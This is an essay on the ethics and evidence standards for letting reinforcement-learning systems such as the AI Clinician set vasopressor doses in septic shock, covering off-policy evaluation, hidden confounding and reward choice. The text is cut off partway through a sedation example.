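# Ethics of delegating medical treatment decisions to learned systems when patients cannot test alternative regimens

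## What is delegated, and why patients cannot try the alternatives

A learned dosing system is software that chooses a treatment or dose using a rule derived from data, usually the records of earlier patients. Older software followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Researchers have built learned systems for mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, blood-sugar control and sepsis, which has become the field's recurring test case (Zhao, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, 2026). The ethical questions are what a hospital or clinician may delegate to these systems, on what evidence and with whose agreement, and who is accountable when a patient is harmed. These questions get harder when the patient cannot try one regimen and then another.

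Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluid alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, and the patient also needs a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020).

In an invented but ordinary case, a 72-year-old woman weighing 70 kg arrives in intensive care with septic shock from a perforated bowel. Over three hours the team gives her 2.1 litres of fluid and starts norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, which now runs at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Her mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is 63 mmHg, and the team is content with that. A learned dosing system linked to her electronic record recommends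 0.30 µg/kg/min for the next four hours. That is three times her current rate and would give her about 5.0 mg of the drug over the four hours instead of 1.7 mg.

The team usually follows the Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). The guidance suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, an initial pressure of 60–65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or older, and a second drug, vasopressin, when the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* describes one intensive care unit that adds vasopressin once norepinephrine passes 0.1 µg/kg/min without holding the pressure. So 0.30 µg/kg/min for a patient whose pressure is already on target is far from what her doctors would do. But they cannot dismiss the advice on the ground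 that their usual practice is proven, because the guideline panel rated the evidence for both the fluid volume and the older patients' pressure range as low certainty.

The size of the disagreement is also plausible. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind. When doctors' vasopressor doses differed from the system's suggestions, the doctors had given less 75% of the time. Patients who got less than it advised fell short by a median of 0.13 µg/kg/min. The middle half of these gaps ran from 0.04 to 0.27, a range that includes the woman's gap of 0.20.

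### Why nobody sees the other outcome

If she had come to a clinic with ordinary high blood pressure, the disagreement would hardly matter. She could take one tablet for a few weeks, measure her pressure, and switch to another if the first did little or made her feel ill. The formal version of this is the n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient takes two treatments in alternating periods, in random order and preferably without knowing which is which. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) planned a similar trial for 300 people with high blood pressure. Each participant would repeat the same drug comparisons, so that a real difference between two drugs could be distinguished from the ordinary swings in that person's pressure. The trial found large differences in response. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment* cites a modelled estimate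 that giving each person their own best drug, instead of the same drug for everyone, would lower pressure by a further 4.4 mmHg.

According to *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024), an N-of-1 trial works only if the treatment's effect appears within a study period and does not carry over for long into the next. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* rules out such trials for acute and rapidly progressing disease.

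Septic shock meets none of the conditions for testing two vasopressor doses in the same patient. Survival, the outcome that matters most, can be observed only once. The patient's condition also changes by the hour. In a recent Japanese trial, patients with an ordinary blood pressure target needed vasopressors for a median of 42 hours, so a second period on the other dose would begin when the patient was already much better or much worse. Any damage from the first dose also carries over. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak warn in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (2026) that critically low pressure risks irreversible organ injury, circulatory collapse and death. Too much vasopressor is also dangerous. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* cites a large trial in which 7% of patients with a high pressure target developed atrial fibrillation,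 an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 3% of those with a low target. Because both too little and too much can cause harm, the team has no safe dose to use while it decides.

An intensive care doctor can test how a dose of norepinephrine affects a patient's blood pressure, because the drug acts quickly and she can turn it up, watch the monitor and turn it down again. But blood pressure is a poor guide to who will live. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a Japanese trial that randomly assigned 518 patients aged 65 or over with septic shock to a target of 80–85 mmHg or 65–70 mmHg. The high-target group received more norepinephrine, a median of 15.6 mg over three days against 9.6 mg, and reached its target in a median of three hours. By day 90, 39.3% of that group had died, against 28.6% of the other.

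Of the 257 high-target patients in the analysis, 101 died, about 28 more than the control group's death rate would have predicted. Nothing in a patient's chart shows whether theirs was one of the extra deaths. The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from 2.6 to 18.9 percentage points, the investigators stopped the trial early, and SEPSISPAM, an earlier European trial of the same two targets, found no difference in mortality. The result does show that the doctors of the woman with the perforated bowel could follow the advice, see exactly the rise in pressure they expected, and still not know whether they had helped her. It does not show that 0.30 is wrong for her, because Endo and colleagues did not test a learned system's doses.

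Let $Y(0.10)$ stand for whether she is alive at 90 days on the lower dose, and $Y(0.30)$ for the same outcome on the higher dose. The effect of the choice on her is $Y(0.30) - Y(0.10)$, but we can observe only one of the two terms.

Trials get around this by comparing groups, which gives an average. It is much harder to tell from a trial whether a given patient departs from that average, and a system that sets individual doses depends on such departures. *Norepinephrine in septic shock* argues that patients with long-standing hypertension, kidney disease or heart trouble may need different blood pressures, and that a single target exposes some of them to needless norepinephrine. Yet *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of SEPSISPAM's 776 patients, found no evidence that patients' baseline characteristics changed which target suited them.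 That analysis concerned fixed targets, so it leaves open whether adjusting the dose every few hours would help. With blood-pressure tablets, a doctor could settle such a question by repeating the comparison in her own patient. That is impossible in septic shock, so any claim that a dose is right for a particular patient has to be inferred from other people.

### How a learned system arrives at a dose

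The woman cannot supply the missing comparison, so the software draws it from past patients who resembled her and received different doses. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of decisions with the highest numerical score, called the reward. It needs a description of the patient's condition at each moment, a list of possible actions, and a reward. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every condition.

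Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital. (Imperial College London's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, described the system as learning from about 100,000 patients, but the researchers used most of those records, 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, only to test the finished policy.) For each patient, they divided up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour windows. They described each window by 48 features, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm then sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar windows, called states. At any moment a new patient belongs to one of these states, and the policy recommends the same treatment for everyone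 in that state.

The actions were the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window. The researchers divided each into five bands. The first band was for no drug, and the other four each held a quarter of the non-zero doses doctors had given.

| Band | Vasopressor, as norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Fluid (mL per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
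| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

Five bands of each make 25 combinations. The jump from 0.10 to 0.30 that alarms the woman's doctors is a single step, from band 3 to band 4. The policy also accounts for how she reached her present state only through the recorded features, so, as Habli and colleagues point out, it can recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. Three days contain 18 windows, and 25 options in each make about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible courses of treatment. Each patient receives only one, and the results of the others go unseen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, show the same problem in a diagram with only three yes-or-no decisions, where most branches still end in responses that no one observed.

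The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. Nothing else affected it, so the software has no blood-pressure target. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for blood pressure may do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor, and this reward avoids that problem. It also leaves out everything a survivor might care about besides survival.

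From the records the researchers counted how often patients in each state, after each action, moved to each other state, to discharge or to death. An algorithm called policy iteration started from a random policy and improved it step by step until no change raised the expected score. The result is a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$: the score to expect if the patient receives $a$ now and the best available treatment afterwards. The policy picks the action with the highest number,

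$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $Q$ in the woman's state is 40 for band 3 and 46 for band 4, with the same fluid. Ignoring a small discount that the researchers put on later rewards, a survival probability $p$ gives an expected score of $100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100$, so the two scores correspond to survival of 70% and 73%. The recommendation of "0.30 µg/kg/min" is based on an estimated gain of three percentage points, and a display that shows only the dose hides how small and uncertain that gain is.

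All of this learning was offline, meaning it used only past records. Nobody gave a patient a dose to see what would happen. Zhao explains that most reinforcement learning in healthcare works this way because exploring unsafe options on patients is unacceptable. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also rules out evaluating its sepsis policy on live patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) has a language model propose the treatments but still uses the earlier design's five-by-five grid and the same Boston database.

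Komorowski and colleagues dropped any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so the policy chooses only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often. So although band 4 is unusual for the woman's team, other doctors have given it to patients in her state. Those doctors had reasons for giving more, some of which were never recorded, and a hospital first has to find out whether the system's estimates are reliable despite the missing information.

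### What passes to the software, and what that unsettles

A hospital can give the same policy different levels of authority. As an adviser, the system shows "0.30" on a screen and the doctor writes whatever order she thinks right. If it acts with approval, it prepares the change to the infusion pump and waits for someone to confirm it. As a closed-loop system, it measures the woman's condition and resets the pump itself. Zhao argues that a hospital should demand more evidence when the action is more immediate and harder to reverse, and the choice among these levels of authority needs its own argument. Komorowski and colleagues envisaged an adviser. But even an adviser takes over part of the doctor's work. Habli and colleagues note that the machine interprets the data, although a human still makes the final decision.

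Consent concerns what the woman, or a relative speaking for her, should know and agree to before software helps set her dose. People agree to a new tablet provisionally and stop if it does not suit them. Here, she would learn anything that might change her mind only after the dose had taken effect, and she may be too ill to answer anyway. Endo and colleagues sought consent before treatment where they could, but in emergencies they started treatment first and asked afterwards.

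If the patient dies, someone has to say who is responsible, whether the team followed the software or overruled it. Many philosophers hold people responsible only for what they control and sufficiently understand, and Habli and colleagues argue that clinicians have less control and understanding when they can neither influence how the software works nor follow it. Assigning responsibility is even harder because no one can see what would have happened on another dose. A death on 0.30 looks the same whether the dose caused it or the infection would have killed her anyway, so investigators can judge little except how sensible the decision was when the team made it.

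The doctor must also decide what to do with a recommendation that she would not have made herself. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which she can either work out her own answer from scratch, in which case the system adds little, or accept its answer blindly. A family doctor who doubts some advice about a tablet can have the patient try it for a month and learn about both the drug and the adviser. An intensive care doctor learns only whether the patient survived on the dose given, and years of such cases will not by themselves teach her when to trust the system.

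## Checking the system's evidence before any patient is treated

The advice to give the woman with the perforated bowel 0.30 µg/kg/min rests on an estimated gain of three percentage points in survival. Off-policy evaluation is the usual way to check such a figure before treating anyone by the software's rule. It estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from records of patients treated under another. For most systems, this is the only evidence. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. They found that 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in patients.

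### How old records can score a new policy

A standard method is importance sampling. It keeps the past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Among those, it gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition, because they stand in for many similar patients who got something else. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the calculation for sepsis. For each decision in patient $i$'s record, take the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient got, and divide it by the probability that doctors chose that dose for patients in the same state. Then multiply the ratios across all $T$ decisions:

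$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the outcomes $R_i$ over all $N$ patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

The effective sample size shows roughly how many patients the estimate rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

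The effective sample size is 100 if 100 patients carry equal weight and the rest carry none, but it is far smaller if a few of those 100 carry most of the weight.

Here is an invented set of 1,000 past patients, each of whom received either a high or a low dose of a vasopressor, once.

| | Very ill | Less ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose: patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| High dose: survivors | 60 (75%) | 19 (95%) | 79 (79%) |
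| Low dose: patients | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Low dose: survivors | 140 (70%) | 630 (90%) | 770 (85.6%) |

Within each severity group, survival was five percentage points higher on the high dose. The totals in the right-hand column make the high dose look harmful because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already likely to die. This is confounding, where the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome. If severity is the only such reason, giving everyone the high dose would save $0.28 \times 75\% + 0.72 \times 95\% = 89.4\%$ of patients, and giving everyone the low dose would save 84.4%.

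Importance sampling can be used to score the policy "high dose for everyone". The 900 low-dose patients get a weight of zero. If the hospital never recorded severity, doctors appear to have given the high dose to one patient in ten at random, so each high-dose patient gets a weight of 10. The estimate is then $10 \times 79 / 1000 = 79\%$, the same as the raw survival rate among high-dose patients. Survival under the doctors' actual mixture of doses was 84.9%, so a committee relying on this estimate would reject a policy that would in fact have raised survival by 4.5 points.

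If the hospital did record severity, a very ill patient on the high dose gets a weight of $280/80 = 3.5$ and a less ill one gets $720/20 = 36$. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{3.5 \times 60 + 36 \times 19}{1000} = 89.4\%,$$

which is correct. But the effective sample size is $1000^2 / (80 \times 3.5^2 + 20 \times 36^2)$, or about 37 patients. Most of the answer depends on the 20 less ill people who got the high dose, of whom one died. Had two more of them died, the estimate would have dropped to 82.2% and the high dose would have looked worse than the low one.

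The wrong estimate had the larger effective sample size, 100 compared with 37. Effective sample size measures how exposed an estimate is to chance, not whether it is confounded.

### Many decisions leave few patients

Septic shock requires a new treatment decision every few hours. If a policy names one dose for each state, a patient's record counts towards evaluating it only if the doctors chose that dose every time. If they agree with the policy half the time, independently at each decision, then six decisions leave $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$ of the records, or about 16 of 1,000. The AI Clinician divides three days into 18 four-hour windows. Over all 18, the same rate of agreement would leave one record in 262,144, and 90% agreement would leave 15% of the records.

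Real agreements between the system and doctors cluster in patients who need little treatment instead of occurring independently, so more records remain than this arithmetic suggests, but those records are unrepresentative. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, so the formula could give an effective sample size of at most 25. Those patients' records covered an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

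In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues concluded that past records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. This is a serious limit for a learned dosing system, which a hospital needs only if it wants to depart from its usual doses.

Other methods use more of the data. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model on the records to predict the score that a policy would earn, so it can include patients who received a different dose from the one the policy would choose. But the estimate depends on the model's predictions for treatments that few patients received, and those predictions can be absurd. A similar model-based estimate in the 2018 study was about 70, on a scale where a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50.

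Using two methods with different weaknesses is a sensible precaution. When Gottesman and colleagues combined weighting with a model, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors. When they used weighting alone, the advantage could no longer be distinguished from noise. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators but treats agreement between them only as a diagnostic, because they can share a false assumption. In the invented example, any method that lacked the severity column would err in the same direction.

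### The AI Clinician's score

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician with a weighted form of importance sampling. They built 500 versions of the model, picked the one with the best lower confidence bound on Boston patients they had set aside, and tested it on the records from other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' treatment had a median score of 56.9 and the policy 84.5. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, these scores correspond to survival of about 78% and 92%, so the policy would prevent nearly two deaths in three. The researchers noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed, so a gain that large was at least as much a reason to doubt the measurement as to believe in the policy.

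They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the recommended doses. For vasopressors, the dose given was close to the recommended dose 58% of the time. But the patients were off vasopressors 83% of the time, and the policy would have given none 70% of the time. If these figures cover the same hours, doctors and the policy must have agreed on giving no vasopressor at least 53% of the time (83 + 70 − 100). So almost all the agreement concerned patients who needed no vasopressor, and such patients are more likely to live whatever the policy recommends.

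Gottesman and colleagues had already tested this kind of evidence on their own policy. They plotted mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses and got the same encouraging U-shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. Then they drew the curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both also produced a U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-authored that paper.

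Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the best-known public criticism, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that, in one of the original paper's own figures, a policy of giving no patient any fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling drops the difficult patients, because when a policy differs from the doctors' treatment of a dying patient, the death doesn't lower its score. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients and showed a case in which a patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the software recommended no treatment.

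In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the score for giving nothing is computed only from patients who received nothing, and these were the healthiest. They considered the AI Clinician's policy, which gives more vasopressor than doctors do, a different case. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single hand-picked patient. They added that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action, and that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

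The reply is right that the rebuilt model proves little about the original, but it is weaker on the main point. Its explanation for the do-nothing score is correct, but it means that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors. A milder version of the same selection could have raised the AI Clinician's score too. Besides the 513 states, there are another 237, almost a third of the total, in which at most one doctor in twenty had done what the policy advises.

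*Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward used.

### Reasons the record leaves out

In the invented example, one missing column reversed the result. A real intensive care record has many gaps. It may not include, for example, a nurse's observation that a patient looks grey or a surgeon's warning that the bowel repair may not hold. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which also uses the Boston records, notes that doctors' decisions about sepsis probably drew on information that was not in the database.

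One gap in the data matters especially for vasopressors. When doctors and family agree that further treatment is futile, the team moves to comfort care and turns the drugs down. In the data this looks like a very sick patient on a low dose who then dies. Suppose that 73.7% of fully treated patients in our patient's state survive on either dose. Suppose also that 5% of the patients on the lower dose and 1% of those on the higher dose were moving to comfort care, and that all of them died. Recorded survival would then be 70% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher, which would account for the software's entire estimated gain even though the doses work equally well.

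The same gap can push a system the other way. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained two systems on the Boston records. The first, MedDT, learned to imitate doctors' doses from the patient's history, including earlier doses. The second was not given earlier doses, and its training gave less weight to common patterns of treatment. MedDT did better on the usual measures, with doses closer to the doctors' and a slightly higher fitted Q-evaluation score (65.3 against 63.4).

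Ren and Liao then changed only the test patients' blood lactate, which tends to rise as shock worsens. As lactate went from low to high, the second system increased its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10%, while MedDT cut its dose by about 15%, with a partial recovery at the most extreme values. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT also recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone. Ren and Liao call this toxic mimicry, meaning that the system copies a pattern that made sense for dying patients and applies it to patients whom doctors are trying to save.

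Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the records do not label which patients were moving to comfort care. The same behaviour can also have another cause. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the untried alternative more highly.

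The audit treats current guidelines as correct, so it would also fail a system that had found a real reason to give less treatment. If a result is alarming, the developers should therefore go back and explain the system's behaviour. Still, neither of the usual scores showed any sign of the behaviour, and the audit needs only the software and a set of old records.

Recording severity does not always solve the problem either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. One policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101, a difference that chance was very unlikely to explain (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could account for it. But the main outcome was disability at three months, which depends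 heavily on the stroke's initial severity, so severity affected the score even though it had been recorded. When Rhee instead scored patients relative to the outcome predicted from their condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.29).

Analysts can calculate how much a missing reason for treatment would matter, although no statistical test can prove that a record contains every reason. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. Analysts set a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could influence treatment and outcome, then calculate the range of values the policy could have within that limit. The estimate is usable if the range is narrow, but if it is wide, the hospital needs better data before it can conclude anything. The comfort-care example, a crude version of this calculation, shows that a difference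 of four patients in a hundred would erase the gain, and a hospital could look for those four by reading the notes.

### Treatments and timings the data cannot support

The records contain almost nothing on many combinations of patient and dose. ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that researchers use to compare policies, was built from the Boston database and has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these, about one in eight, appear more than 20 times in the records, and the simulator has to use invented outcomes for the rest.

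*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much a simulator's results depend on what it assumes about rare treatments. By default, the simulator assumes that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones for a patient in the same state. Choosing treatments at random then gives 78% survival, the same as the doctors' choices. If the simulator instead assumes that every patient who gets a rare treatment dies, random choice gives less than 1% survival. It is impossible to tell from the records which assumption is nearer the truth.

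Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as the ends of an interval, and calling one policy better only when its lowest value is above the other's highest. On a sepsis simulator whose behaviour they knew exactly, none of the 152,237 comparisons that passed this test was wrong. When they had to estimate the effects of common treatments from limited records, as a hospital would, about one in ten of the comparisons that passed was wrong.

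On ICU-Sepsis itself, the test settled only 6.6% of the comparisons that involved rare treatments, or 46.3% on the assumption that rare treatments are no better than common ones. Anyone who hopes that software will find a neglected but better dose cannot make that assumption. A policy confined to well-recorded treatments avoids the problem because its estimated value does not depend on invented results. The AI Clinician's cut-off of five appearances is a weak safeguard of this kind, so the doctors should ask how many patients in this woman's state received band 4.

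The four-hour windows can also obscure the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure falls at one o'clock and the doctor raises the vasopressor at two, both events land in the same window, and the software may learn that the fall followed the drug. Frost and colleagues measured this effect in intensive care patients on insulin. Grouping the data into windows reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of their pairs of blood-sugar readings and insulin changes.

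They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They trained three algorithms on records with the original timings and, separately, on the same records grouped into time windows. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician whose records it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original timings. The retrospective evaluation, run on the same grouped data, predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

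The 60% does not carry over to sepsis, because the simulated patients had diabetes and the simulator spaced its decisions at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The more general finding is that a fault in data preparation can carry into the evaluation and go undetected there. Komorowski and colleagues accepted in 2019 that four-hour intervals were coarse, and 43 of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review had resampled their data in a similar way. Developers can check for the fault by scoring the finished policy on records that keep the original times.

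### What agreement with doctors proves

Developers often show that clinicians approve of the software's doses. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this carefully in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. They trained GLUCOSE, which recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery, on 5,228 patients. Two senior endocrinologists then wrote down the doses they would have given 20 test patients. For the ten from the hospital that supplied the training data, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units, compared with 1.97 for the doses the treating doctors gave. For the ten from other hospitals, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24. Two other doctors, both senior intensivists, rated the dosing plans without knowing their source, and scored GLUCOSE's as high as the human plans or higher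 for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

This is good evidence that the doses are not bizarre, since it would probably have exposed an obvious coding error or a habit of giving insulin to patients with low blood sugar. It is much weaker evidence that patients would do better. The endocrinologists had the benefit of hindsight because they could see each patient's whole record, including the insulin given and the blood sugar that followed. Their doses are an expert opinion about 20 people, and nobody gave those doses to see whether they worked.

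Average agreement is also weak evidence about the cases in which the software would change treatment. GLUCOSE's recommendation exactly matched the dose given 27.3% of the time in the first hospital and 20.3% in the others. The largest disagreements came at a blood sugar of around 140 mg/dL, where the first hospital's clinicians had given an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. Any benefit or harm from adopting the system would come from disagreements like these. Desman and colleagues found that blood sugar stayed in range most often when the dose given matched the advice, but even a useless policy can produce this U-shaped pattern.

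The estimated rewards need similar care. GLUCOSE's estimated reward was higher than the clinicians' by 1.29 points on the internal test and by 0.39 on records from other hospitals. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the internal test, which inflates the first figure. The second is based on 649 patients, after they excluded 4,838 whose drug records were unclear. They ask for a silent trial and then a prospective clinical trial before anyone relies on the system.

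Insulin is also the easier case. Blood sugar responds within hours and is what the doctor wants to control, so a clinician who tries 1.8 units soon learns something useful. A panel of intensivists asked about 0.30 µg/kg/min would compare it with the doses they usually give. Their disapproval would show only that the dose is unusual, which the woman's doctors already know.

### What a committee should ask to see

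Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned treatment policy as a six-rung ladder, in which higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The right-hand column applies the ladder to a vasopressor system.

| Rung | Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the software's version of the decision match the clinical one? | Clinicians' review of the patient states, dose bands, time windows and chosen outcome |
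| Identification | Can these records support the comparison? | Counts of similar patients on each dose; a list of unrecorded reasons for dosing |
| Estimation | Does the policy do better than present care? | Two or more estimators, effective sample sizes, confidence intervals, simple rival policies |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results by patient group, under hidden confounding, and with altered inputs |
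| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | A silent trial, then controlled use |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, and a plan for withdrawal |

The first four rungs need only old records, so a committee can require all four before the software affects anybody's care. Next can come a silent trial, which runs the system on current patients without showing its output to their doctors. This can reveal missing data and strange recommendations, but not whether patients would have lived longer on the recommended doses.

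Some of the most useful checks take little effort. The committee can ask the unit's own doctors and nurses to list their reasons for raising or holding back a vasopressor, and check which of those reasons the software receives. It can have someone read the notes of a sample of patients who died on low doses, to find out how many were moving to comfort care. It can also ask the developers to rebuild the model several times from different random starting points. When Gottesman and colleagues did this with a simple model that had 100 patient states, the rebuilt versions gave the same advice as the original only 26% of the time. If rebuilding moves the woman from band 4 back to band 3, the recommendation of 0.30 depends on the random starting point.

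The effective sample must be large enough to support the gain the developers claim. Rhee uses a threshold of about 10% of the patients, and the stroke data reached only 0.21%, but a fixed percentage doesn't account for the size of the claimed gain. Estimating a survival rate of 73% to within three percentage points either way takes about 840 effective patients. An estimate based on 25 or 37 effective patients cannot support a claimed gain of three points, however many thousands of records the developers started with.

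The project should stop, at least until the developers have fixed the cause, if any of these turns up:

- A policy of random doses, or of no treatment, scores as well as the doctors on the same evaluation. The evaluation cannot then tell good care from bad, and the system's own score means nothing.
- The estimated gain disappears when analysts adjust the outcome for how ill patients were on arrival, leave out patients moving to comfort care, or allow for a modest unrecorded difference between the dose groups.
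- The system gives less support as patients get sicker, and neither the developers nor the clinicians can explain why.
- The gain comes mainly from treatments that the records hardly contain. Here the developers may be able to rescue the project by restricting the policy to well-recorded doses and evaluating it again, though it will then depart less from what doctors already do.
- The developers will not let an independent statistician rerun the evaluation. Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 and wrote their critique without it; Komorowski and colleagues say that they put it online the following January. Researchers can wait a few months for code, but a hospital should have it before the first patient does.

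## Deciding which outcomes the system should aim for

If a vasopressor system passes all of these checks, the committee knows that its policy would probably earn a high reward, but whether this is good for patients depends on what the reward counts. The AI Clinician's reward counted only survival, so a patient who recovered fully and one who survived but could no longer feed herself earned the same score. When developers choose such a reward, they judge how much different outcomes are worth, and that single judgement applies to every patient the system will advise on.

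A patient trying out blood-pressure tablets can learn how much dizziness she would put up with while taking them. If a patient is in septic shock, someone must either have asked her in advance what she would accept or assume it.

### Two doses and a missing number

In a hypothetical example, dose A saves 80% of patients, but 30% of the survivors are severely disabled. Dose B saves 76%, and 10% of the survivors are severely disabled.

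| Per 1,000 patients | Healthy survivors | Severely disabled survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose A | 560 | 240 | 200 |
| Dose B | 684 | 76 | 240 |

Dose A prevents 40 more deaths and leaves 164 more people severely disabled. To compare the two, count healthy survival as 1, death as 0 and disabled survival as $v$. Dose A then scores $0.56 + 0.24v$ and dose B scores $0.684 + 0.076v$. The scores are equal when

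$$v = \frac{0.684 - 0.56}{0.24 - 0.076} \approx 0.76.$$

A person whose $v$ is 0.76 would be indifferent between certain survival with the disability and a gamble with a 76% chance of healthy survival and a 24% chance of death. Anyone with a lower $v$ should prefer dose B. At 0.5, for example, B scores 0.722 and A scores 0.68. Some people regard severe disability as worse than death, which makes their $v$ negative.

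A system trained on mortality picks dose A for all of them, because counting only deaths is the same as setting $v$ to 1. A serious argument for doing so is that a lower $v$ treats saving people who will be disabled as less worthwhile. If developers apply it carelessly, that includes people who were disabled before they fell ill and who value their lives as much as anyone else does. But setting $v$ to 1 is still a choice, and it overrides the preferences of patients who would accept a higher risk of death to avoid living with severe disability.

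Developers often choose survival because hospitals record deaths reliably and later disability poorly. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela warn in *Ethics of medical AI* against valuing an outcome merely because software can use it. Other convenient measures have worse faults. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early.

### How one weight changed sedation

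The choice of goal can change the doses themselves. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to build two policies for hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative, including propofol. The reward in each hour $t$ of a stay lasting $T$ hours was

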